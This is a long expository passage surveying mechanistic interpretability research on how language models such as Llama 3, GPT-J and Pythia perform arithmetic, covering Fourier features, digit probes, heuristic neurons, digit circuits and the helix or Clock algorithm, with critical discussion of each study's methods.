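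Better evidence came two years later from Llama-3.1-8B, again without fine-tuning. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and found that the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then turns 14 into February. They trained probes on plain sums to read waves of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 from the residual stream at layer 18. They then used the probes' directions to overwrite those waves while the model answered questions about months, weekdays and hours, and the answers shifted towards the new sum. The change had to be ten times the natural strength of the waves. They take this as a sign that the waves alone may not override everything later layers do.

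Activation patching gave a similar result. Patching from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt raised the probability of 14, but also of 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need a hundreds digit for calendar questions. The waves they list would have this effect because each has a period that divides 100, so each takes the same value at 14 and 114.

They traced the calculation to 28 MLP neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Each neuron writes to waves of a single period. Ablating the 28 lowered accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in that MLP instead left accuracy at 86%. Two of the 28 handle parity, and ablating just these two on the months task moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

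Llama-3.1-8B thus uses Fourier features without special training on addition, but not necessarily in the same way as GPT-2-XL. In GPT-2-XL, attention matters most for the fast waves, whereas in Llama a few MLP neurons combine the operands and write waves of every period, including the fast ones. The detailed work covers only one model, and Feucht and colleagues do not claim that the mechanism extends beyond it.

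### Reading a number digit by digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, arrived at periodic representations by studying the mistakes that models make. They gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100, and for sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit. When asked which of two numbers was larger, where the two differed in only one digit, the model was wrong 8% of the time if that digit was the hundreds and 6% if it was the units. A model that stored numbers as positions on a line would distinguish 171 from 971 much more easily than 171 from 172.

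Levy and Geva then trained circular probes on the activations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each probe is a linear map from the residual stream to a plane, trained so that digit $t$ in base $b$ lands at the angle $2\pi t/b$. One probe reads the units digit, another the tens digit, and so on, and the digits together give the number. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. From the third layer on, the base-10 probes recovered the whole number with an average accuracy of 0.91 in Llama and 0.92 in Mistral. In most other bases, accuracy stayed below 0.2. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time.

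Llama 3 has single-token numbers, so this means it learned the digits of those tokens from text. The result is less surprising for Mistral, which reads numbers digit by digit.

To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's component by half a circle in layer 3, which should add 5 to that digit modulo 10. For the tens digit of 375, this should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. In about half of all cases it came close, for instance with the changed digit off by one. Intervening on a linear representation of the number's value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

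So the circles affect the answer but only partly control it. The researchers had to magnify the flipped component by a factor of 19, the largest at which the model still answered with a number. They note that some information may already have left the token by layer 3 and that the model may also represent the number in other ways.

These tests also don't distinguish separate digits from smooth waves. For the units digit, the two are the same, a feature of period 10. For the tens digit, a probe could do almost as well with a smooth wave of period 100. With a suitable rotation, the wave's angle is never more than 16.2 degrees from the point for the correct digit, and the points are 36 degrees apart, so the correct point is always the nearest. Rotating that wave by half a turn also changes 375 into 325, just as changing the tens digit would.

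On a smooth wave of period 100, the angles of 47 and 55 add up to the angle of 102, which is also the angle of 2, so the tens digit comes out right without a carry. A method that adds the tens digits separately would need the carry from the units. High probe accuracy in base 10 is therefore compatible with both schoolbook addition and a method without carries.

### Why different models arrive at the same periods

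Many models represent numbers periodically. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe from sine and cosine waves and used it on the number embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. The probe identified numbers it had not seen in training almost perfectly in every model except OLMo 2 32B. That model's embeddings barely resemble waves, yet it got only 0.05% of the addition questions wrong. Kadlčík and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt how far the conclusions of Zhou and colleagues generalise. However, they probed only the embeddings, and later layers could build waves that the embeddings lack.

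*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) compared the embeddings of eight models from the same three families and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them. Wave-based probes also decoded numbers from most internal layers while the models processed ordinary text.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) investigated where the shared periods come from and found that they arise easily. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in the number embeddings of transformers, in language models with other architectures and in older kinds of word vectors. They even appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

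A peak in the spectrum does not mean that the embeddings separate numbers by last digit. Fu and colleagues prove that it is necessary for a linear probe to work but not sufficient, with a construction in which the embedding of $n$ is a single number:

$$e(n)=A\,(n \bmod 10)+B\left\lfloor \frac{n}{10}\right\rfloor .$$

With $A=5$ and $B=0.03$, every number below 1,000 that ends in 8 maps to a value between 40 and 43, and every number that ends in 9 maps to a value between 45 and 48, so a linear probe can read the last digit without error. With $B=31$, the values for numbers ending in 8 range from 40 to over 3,100 and mix with those for other last digits, and the best linear probe is right about 11% of the time. The spectral peak at period 10 is equally high in both cases, because the second term shifts the average for each last digit by the same amount.

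Trained networks can also have a strong Fourier peak at period 10 without a probe being able to recover a number's last digit from its embedding. Fu and colleagues trained models of roughly 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and probed their number embeddings for the last digit, using a score where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text through a recurrent memory, had a stronger peak at period 10 but scored no better than chance.

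They criticise earlier work, including that of Zhou and colleagues, for inferring arithmetic structure from spectra. The criticism applies more to the GPT-J and Phi-2 results than to the GPT-2-XL results, which the filtering experiment also supports. Pretrained GPT-2-XL also passes the stricter test, with a score of 99.4 for the last digit.

The usable structure depends on what the model can learn from the text around numbers. Fu and colleagues changed the training text but not the architecture. When they replaced each number with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the peaks remained but the last-digit score fell to chance. When they moved number sequences into unrelated texts, the score fell from 85.4 to 28.8. Restricting the transformer to 64 tokens of context lowered it to 72.0. The model pretrained on normal text learned considerably faster than the one pretrained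 with random numbers when both were fine-tuned on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers.

Training on arithmetic can also produce the structure, but only if the numbers span several tokens. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition alone, with a token for every number from 0 to 999. After training on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit clustered at the same point on a circle, and a circular probe predicted the last digit with 84% accuracy. After training on sums that fit into three digits, accuracy was 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

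The reason lies in what the model has to compute. A nine-digit number is three tokens of three digits each, and every token of the answer, counted from the right, satisfies

$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1 and $\gamma_0=0$. This is column addition with a thousand digits instead of ten. Working modulo 1000 rewards the model for tracking remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, all of which divide 1000. When the whole sum fits into one token, nothing ever wraps around, and the model can add in some other way. To rule out the length of the numbers as the cause, the researchers repeated the test on six-digit sums with two tokenizers. The periods appeared when a number took two tokens and were absent when most numbers took one.

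This also explains why the GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch did not develop fast waves. Its questions and answers were all single tokens, so addition did not require them. The pretrained model had already learned them from text.

Fu and colleagues also trained models on sums in base 15 and base 16. The base-15 models learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. With base 16, the spectral peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. Their explanation is that 10 and 15 are each the product of two different primes, which lets a model split the problem into two smaller ones, while 16 is a power of 2 and allows no such split.

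## The bag of heuristics in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J

Fourier features describe how a model represents numbers, but not which neurons compute an answer from two operands. Nikankin and colleagues looked for those neurons in four pretrained models with no special training in arithmetic: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They conclude that thousands of neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first operand or a result between 150 and 180, and together make the right answer score higher than the alternatives. They also conclude that the models neither follow a general procedure nor recall stored results.

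### Which layers do the arithmetic

Earlier work had already found the layers that matter. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used activation patching on whole layers, one token position at a time, and measured how far the model moved towards the answer to the question that supplied the activation. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of the right answer before and after the patch, and $p'$ and $q'$ those of the answer to the other question. The effect of the patch is

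$$E=\frac12\left(\frac{q'}{p'}+\frac{p}{q}\right)-1.$$

A patch with no effect scores 0. A patch that raises the probability of the other answer from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.4 scores (3 + 2)/2 − 1 = 1.5.

In GPT-J, patching had large effects in the first MLP layer at the operands, and in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20 at the last token. A large effect in a late MLP layer could mean that the layer holds either the operands or the answer. To find out which, Stolfo and colleagues patched between questions with different operands and the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The attention layers kept their effect, but the late MLP layers lost most of theirs. At the last token, the MLPs in the second half of the network accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs, measured on a logarithmic scale, when the answers differed,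 and 4.4% when they were the same. Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B behaved the same way. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that attention carries the operands to the last token, where late MLPs produce the answer.

This division of work is fairly specific to arithmetic. The late MLPs' share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to look up a number in the prompt, and 4.2% for facts such as which country has Paris as its capital. Of the 400 most important neurons in layer 19 for sums in numerals, half were also among the top 400 for sums in number words. About 10% were among the top 400 for facts, which is what chance would produce.

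*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) used the logit lens to find a similar route in GPT-NeoX-20B. The operands were leading predictions only after attention layers, never after MLP layers. On larger sums, the right answer began to rise around layer 35 of 44. Neither study explains what the late MLPs compute.

### 226 − 68 inside Llama 3

Nikankin and colleagues gave their models four-token prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", with operands up to 300 and no worked examples. They kept only prompts the model answered correctly. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to test it.

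Working out 226 − 68 = 158 on paper takes two borrows. The units column borrows because 8 is larger than 6, which leaves 1 in the tens column, so that column has to borrow to subtract 6. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the calculation starts with the first MLP layer, which works on each token separately and adds information about the number. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68.

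Attention then moves this information to the equals sign. One head in layer 2 copies from the operator, one in layer 15 copies from the second operand and one in layer 16 copies from the first. To test whether these heads bring anything else, the researchers cut off the earlier attention into the positions the heads read, and the circuit worked as well as before. So 226 and 68 apparently don't interact until both have reached the equals sign.

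Linear probes trained at every layer and position confirm the timing, since they recovered the answer with high accuracy only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. Six attention heads were enough for a faithfulness of at least 0.96 in addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90, so its route from operands to answer is less simple.

The researchers then patched each neuron in the later MLP layers separately and found that few had a large effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the activations of the rest with averages. Over layers 16 to 31, that makes 3,200 neurons per operation. On average, the sets for two different operations share 54% of the neurons that belong to either.

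### What a neuron responds to

To find out what these neurons do, Nikankin and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation for every pair of operands. Many of the resulting maps show a recognizable pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is strongly active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68.

Nikankin and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream, to see which number tokens it promotes. Some neurons are active when the result has a certain property, and they raise the logits of numbers with that property. The researchers call these direct heuristics. Other neurons respond to only one operand, and the tokens they promote often have no clear relation to the answer. The researchers call these indirect heuristics and think they prepare information for later layers.

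They sorted the patterns into five types:

| Type | The neuron is active when | Example from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | subtractions with a result from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | subtractions with a result divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | certain digits of an operand or the result have set values | additions with a 6 in the tens place of the result |
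| Identical operands | both operands are the same | subtractions of a number from itself, where the neuron raises 0 |
| Several results | the result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | divisions with the result 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

An automatic rule then assigned neurons to heuristics. Take the heuristic "the result lies between 150 and 180" in subtraction. Let $H$ be the set of all prompts that meet this condition and $k$ their number. For every prompt, the rule takes the neuron's activation. If the heuristic is direct, the rule multiplies this activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives the right answer. Let $A_k$ be the $k$ prompts with the highest values. The neuron gets the label if

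$$\frac{|A_k\cap H|}{k}\ge 0.6.$$

With operands up to 300, a little over 4,000 subtractions have a result in this interval, so about 2,500 of the neuron's top 4,000 or so prompts must be among them. A neuron can receive several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation received at least one.

### How rough rules single out one number

A few heuristics together can determine the answer to 226 − 68, though no single one does. In the table, the interval from 150 to 180 comes from the real neuron, and the other three rules are invented examples of the types above.

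| Candidate | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Even | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | Rules met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 153 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| 156 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 168 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |

Only 158 meets all four rules. If each rule adds the same amount to the logits of the numbers it favours, 158 wins by one rule's worth, and no component has to work out 158 by itself or keep track of a borrow. With hundreds of such neurons active, some can fail without changing the answer. (The two remainder rules amount to the Fourier features of period 2 and 5, and the intervals do the job of the slow waves.)

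The labels describe when a neuron is active but not how the network computes the condition. A neuron that is active only when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180 must subtract the operands, at least roughly. A single neuron can do this if the residual stream holds the sizes of both operands along some direction. For 226 − 68, a weighted sum that counts 226 positively and 68 negatively measures the difference. Neurons in Llama multiply two weighted sums, after a nonlinear function has suppressed the negative values of one of them, and such a product can be large within a band and small or negative outside it. Some researchers read the same neurons as parts of a calculation on a helix.

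### Removing the heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to show that the model depends on these neurons. In one, they removed one heuristic at a time, such as "the first operand is even", by setting all neurons with that label to zero. They tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't, all of which it had answered correctly before. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95% on the prompts that fit, and generally fell less on the others.

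The model still got about two thirds of the matching prompts right. The researchers give two reasons. Some neurons are inactive on prompts where their labels predict they will be active, so removing them changes nothing there. The model also uses several heuristics on each prompt, so the remaining ones can still favour the right answer.

The other experiment therefore started from the prompt and ablated the neurons that best matched the heuristics that applied to it. For 226 − 68, these include heuristics for an even first operand, an even result and a result between 150 and 180. The control ablated equally many neurons with labels that did not apply. Ablating the matching neurons lowered accuracy far more in all four models. In Pythia, ablating 25 of them per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

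This is good evidence that the labels identify the neurons a given prompt depends on, and the control rules out general damage as the explanation. But the result is partly built into the method. For direct heuristics, the matching rule already takes into account how much a neuron raises the right answer. A neuron labelled "result between 150 and 180" therefore favours right answers in that interval, and removing many such neurons should hurt performance on exactly those prompts.

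The ablations are weaker evidence for the claim that there is no procedure behind the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as an unordered combination. But a network that subtracted column by column could also have neurons for particular digits, and removing the ones a prompt needs would also make it fail. A more telling experiment would test whether the neurons' contributions simply add up or later neurons depend on the output of earlier ones in a fixed order. The indirect heuristics suggest at least some order, since they seem to supply later layers with information about the operands.

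### Wrong answers

Llama 3 8B gets 97% of the additions right, 96% of the subtractions, 92% of the divisions and 84% of the multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for its mistakes. A prompt might have too few heuristic neurons, or its neurons might promote the right answer too weakly.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which is evidence against the idea that the model fails because it has too few heuristics. But in total these neurons added slightly less to the logit of the right answer. The researchers conclude that the heuristics fail mainly because they promote the right answer poorly.

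The difference and the sample are both small, and the measure ignores the competing answers. In the table above, 168 meets three of the four rules, so a wrong answer can win because some neurons support it too strongly, even if the right answer loses no support. Measuring the gap between the right answer and the model's answer would have tested the explanation more directly. It would also show whether the neurons predict the particular mistake, and if they do, that would be strong support for the theory.

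### From step 23,000 to step 143,000

A model could learn heuristics early and replace them later, or learn them late on top of some other method. Nikankin and colleagues could check for this in Pythia because its developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many stages of training. They examined 13, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000.

The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually during training. The share of these neurons that already had the same label as in the finished model rose steadily across checkpoints. On average, the neurons that a checkpoint had in common with the finished model accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution. The other heuristic neurons at earlier checkpoints mattered less, and the model later stopped relying on them. Ablating the heuristics that applied to a prompt sharply reduced accuracy at every checkpoint,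 so the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced a different method.

The experiment started at step 23,000 because that was the earliest checkpoint with good performance on arithmetic. It therefore covers how Pythia refined its method but not how the model first acquired one. It would not have detected a short phase of memorisation before that step, for example.

### Which prompts, which types

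The circuits describe only how the models answer questions they get right. This excludes few questions for Llama 3. But without worked examples, Pythia-6.9B answers only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions correctly, and GPT-J manages 23% and 9%. Both do better on division, at 75% and 64%, but half of the division prompts have the answer 0. So for subtraction, the evidence from these two models covers only a small minority of questions. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 69% of additions and 78% of subtractions right in the study by Stolfo and colleagues. Nikankin and colleagues reasonably left out the examples so that the circuit wouldn't include components that read them, but this meant studying GPT-J in a setting where it does much worse. The main support for their claim comes from the two Llama models, where the ablations also had a larger effect.

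The types of heuristic came from people looking at activation maps, which Nikankin and colleagues name as a limitation because a model may use categories that humans would not think of. There are also many possible labels, including 1,330 patterns for a three-digit number with at least one digit fixed, dozens of remainders and many intervals, so a neuron might fit one without being important for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues don't report how many neurons outside the top 200 get a label, so it's hard to know how impressive the 91% is. Chance alone would rarely produce a 60% match with a narrow label, but a neuron with a mild preference for small numbers could easily match a broad one such as "first operand below 100".

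The labels are approximate, too. The researchers tested only a sample of intervals, so a neuron that is active for operands from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200". They had no correct labels to compare theirs with, and chose the threshold of 0.6 after estimating by hand how many false labels and missed neurons different values produced.

A more important limit for carries is that the study did not test directly for a column procedure. Every number is a single token, so any borrowing would have to happen inside the network, but Nikankin and colleagues probed for the answer and not for borrows or column differences. They inferred the absence of a column procedure from what the neurons respond to. They also note that schoolbook methods depend on separate digits and that results might differ in models that read numbers digit by digit.

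### Circuits for single digits

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues also studied Llama 3 8B, and their account is more orderly. They argue that separate groups of MLP neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer in parallel, even though the model reads and writes each number as one token. The hybrid answer 573 described earlier, with two digits from one sum and the last digit from another, comes from this study.

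They selected the neurons by how well their activations distinguish pairs of digits. For the units column, each sum belongs to a class $c$ according to its two units digits, so 347 + 231 and 237 + 361 are both in the class "7 + 1". If $n_c$ is the number of sums in a class, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation in it, and $\mu$ is the overall mean, the neuron's Fisher score is

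$$F=\frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_c-\mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\sigma_c^2}.$$

A high score means that the activation depends mainly on the units digits. Neurons that scored above a threshold formed the units circuit, and the same calculation for the other columns gave the tens and hundreds circuits.

Replacing the activations of the hundreds circuit in layers 15 to 24 raised the probability of the intended hybrid answer from 0.2% to 45.8%, and the model gave that answer for 68.5% of the pairs. No other hybrid gained more than about 5 points. The units circuit was less cleanly separated, since patching it added 31 points to the probability of the intended answer but also 11 points to that of the answer with both the units and tens digits replaced. The effects were weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the three addition patches produced the intended answer for only 15% to 34% of the pairs. In OLMo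 2 7B, the range was 44% to 54%.

The three digit circuits together contain about 60% of the MLP neurons in each relevant layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found 1.5% sufficient. The Fisher score measures whether a neuron's activation varies with the digits, and many activations may vary this way without affecting the answer. Swapping so much of a layer is an imprecise intervention, even if the answer changes in the intended digit.

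### What happens to a carry

The main experiments left out sums with carries, so they cover the easier part of addition. Only about 30% of random three-digit sums have no carry out of the units or tens column. Baeumel and colleagues ran a separate test with carries on Llama 3 8B. They took the units circuit's activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units produce a carry, and inserted them into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 582 if the units circuit also passes on the carry, and 572 if it holds only the digit.

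The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The same happened in the tens column, where the model favoured 528 over 628 when the tens circuit's activations came from 347 + 482 = 829. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the digit circuits work largely independently and that other components probably handle the carry.

The test shows that changing the units circuit doesn't send a carry to the tens, but it doesn't show where the model determines the carry. The result doesn't require a separate carry component, because the tens neurons could compute the carry from the operands, which are both available at the last position. In the patched run their input is still 347 + 231, which has no carry, so they would produce a 7 whatever the units circuit did. A bag of heuristics would behave the same way, because a neuron for results between 570 and 580 also takes its input directly from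 the operands. The experiment therefore doesn't favour digit circuits over heuristics.

### Are heuristic neurons pieces of digit circuits?

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the two accounts describe the same neurons. Among the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores in each circuit and layer, many showed patterns like those Nikankin and colleagues had described. The patterns generally suited the circuit. For example, a neuron for even results was in the units circuit, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit. On this reading, each heuristic neuron makes a small contribution to computing one digit. Baeumel and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. It also selects neurons that are sensitive to one column, so it would tend to find neurons that fit this reading.

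Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe depend on more than one column. Whether a result lies between 150 and 180 depends on its hundreds and tens digits together. Divisibility by 8 depends on the last three digits, so for results below 1,000, the neuron that responds to multiples of 8 in subtraction depends on the whole number. In multiplication, which Baeumel and colleagues did not study, one neuron responds when an operand or the result is divisible by 13, a property with no simple relation to decimal digits. If most of the model's accuracy came from neurons tied to one column, "bag" would be a misleading word for them, so it would be useful to know how many of the 3,200 neurons depend on more than one.

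### Symbols, word problems and code

Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts made of numerals and an operator. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether the same neurons work when the calculation appears as a word problem or as Python code. They studied Llama 3 8B and the 3B and 1B versions of Llama 3.2. Llama 3 8B gets 97% of multiplications right in code but only 75% in plain symbols, and the 1B model gets 73% in code and 21% in symbols.

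For each format and operation, the researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, using only correctly answered prompts. The lists for the three formats overlapped most when they held the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Longer lists included more neurons that mattered in only one format. The researchers then kept the neurons that appeared in all three lists and replaced the activations of the other MLP neurons in those layers with their averages. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to that of the full model when the lists had 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed more. Averaging out only the shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness, while doing the same to random sets of the same size made little difference.

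Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that the model solved in code but not in symbols, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. Copying activations from word problems to symbols gave similar results. They infer that the model uses one circuit for all formats and fails when that circuit is in the wrong state.

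The repair shows that the neurons have a common meaning across formats, since activations from code work in a symbolic prompt. It is weaker evidence about why the model failed. Stolfo and colleagues found that the late MLP layers at the last token already contain the answer, so copying those layers' activations from a successful run partly amounts to giving the model the answer. The original error could occur earlier, for example in attention heads that bring the wrong information to the last position. Naganna and colleagues left attention and the earlier layers unchanged throughout, and they leave the routing of operands to later work.

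They also applied the matching rule with its threshold of 0.6 to the shared neurons, separately in each format. If the labels captured what a neuron does, they should not depend on whether the sum appears in symbols or in code. The results are mixed:

| Operation (Llama 3 8B) | Shared neurons | With a label | Same set of labels in all three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 594 | 53.9% |
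| Subtraction | 803 | 761 | 23.5% |
| Multiplication | 733 | 733 | 20.1% |
| Division | 768 | 424 | 24.8% |

The last column averages 30.6%. This measure is strict, because a neuron with several labels fails if one of them differs. The labels here are broad families such as "range of the result". A more lenient measure, the number of labels a neuron has in both formats divided by the number it has in either, averages 0.75. Both values are far above what the researchers got after shuffling the labels at random. Most neurons thus keep much of their role across formats. The evidence for their labels is weaker than the evidence for the neurons themselves, because the exact label often changes, and a quarter of the shared addition neurons and almost half of the shared division neurons get no label at all.

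## The helix and the Clock algorithm, and whether they contradict the heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic without a general procedure. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that all three add with a general procedure called the Clock algorithm. The algorithm represents each number as angles on several circles and adds the angles, much as people find the time five hours after nine by moving the hour hand. Researchers first found it in a much smaller network that adds modulo 113.

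### Addition on a circle of 113 numbers

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the result exceeded 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. The network first memorised the training questions and got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

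They then worked out the network's method from its weights. The network places each number on a few circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, counting up by one moves the point by $k/113$ of a turn, so with $w_k=2\pi k/113$ the number $a$ has the coordinates $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two operands according to the standard identities

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),$$

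$$\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).$$

The output stage scores each candidate answer $c$ with a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies, which is largest for the right answer. The network does not need to subtract 113, because a full turn brings the point back to where it was.

One circle is enough in principle, since 113 is prime and every number lands on its own point, but neighbouring points are hard to tell apart. The network uses five circles, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the $k$ = 14 circle, a candidate that is 8 too large scores 0.998 out of a possible 1. Over all five circles, if they count equally, it scores about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

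Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing or removing parts of the network's activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a polynomial in sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the parts that correspond to $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ lowered it by 77%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Together, these results are strong evidence that the network follows the procedure.

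Nanda and colleagues called the method Fourier multiplication. The name Clock came later, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes. The same paper points out that training settings can change which mechanism a small network learns. Even for modular addition, networks don't always learn the Clock. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that some one-layer transformers learn a different method, which they called the Pizza.

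### 36 + 59 by angles

For ordinary addition, a model needs circles that suit decimal numbers. With periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the sum 36 + 59 looks like this:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | it is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | it ends in 5 |
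| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | its last two digits are 95 |

The circle of period 100 gives the tens digit without a carry, as it did for 47 + 55, and the circles with shorter periods make the last digit less sensitive to small errors.

Adding angles is harder for a network than adding vectors. On the circle of period 100, 36 has the coordinates (−0.637, 0.771) and 59 has (−0.844, −0.536). Adding these coordinates gives a point in the direction of 171°, halfway between the two angles. To get their sum, 342°, the network has to multiply coordinates. The first coordinate of the answer is (−0.637)(−0.844) − (0.771)(−0.536) = 0.951, which is the cosine of 342°. Attention can bring both points to the last position and add them there, but the products presumably come from the MLPs.

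These circles can't tell 115 from 15, so a model also needs some separate record of size.

### A helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models keep that record as a straight line next to the circles. A line combined with one circle gives the shape of a coiled spring, a helix, and they use the word for a line with four circles too. For a number $a$, they model the residual stream at its token as

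$$h(a)=C\,B(a)^{\top},\qquad B(a)=\Bigl[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\Bigr],$$

where $C$ is a matrix that they fit by linear regression separately for each layer. Nine numbers thus stand in for a vector that has 4,096 entries in GPT-J.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with a short instruction before each sum. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. GPT-J did far worse in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues, who used larger numbers and no instruction. Most of the detailed work is on GPT-J, whose neurons are simpler than Llama's.

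"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a sum with the wrong first operand and inserting the vector for the right one. The paper measures how much this raises the logit of the right answer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. It also replaces the real vector with approximations based on the helix, the nine strongest principal components or a polynomial with nine terms. The figures below are for the layer where each did best, for addition and five other tasks.

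| Task | Full activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \bmod 2$ | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| $a\times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $x$, given $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the real vector's effect. Nine principal components capture as much of the variation as any nine dimensions can, but they recover less of the effect, so the helix must be closer to what the model uses when it adds. Most of the helix's effect comes from its circles, which score 6.83 without the line.

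On the last three tasks the helix does worse than the principal components. On division it does no better than a polynomial, so the waves contribute nothing there. In the final task the model only has to repeat $a$, and the helix recovers about two thirds of the effect, which suggests that it leaves out part of what identifies a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the models may represent numbers with additional structure and limit their claim to addition.

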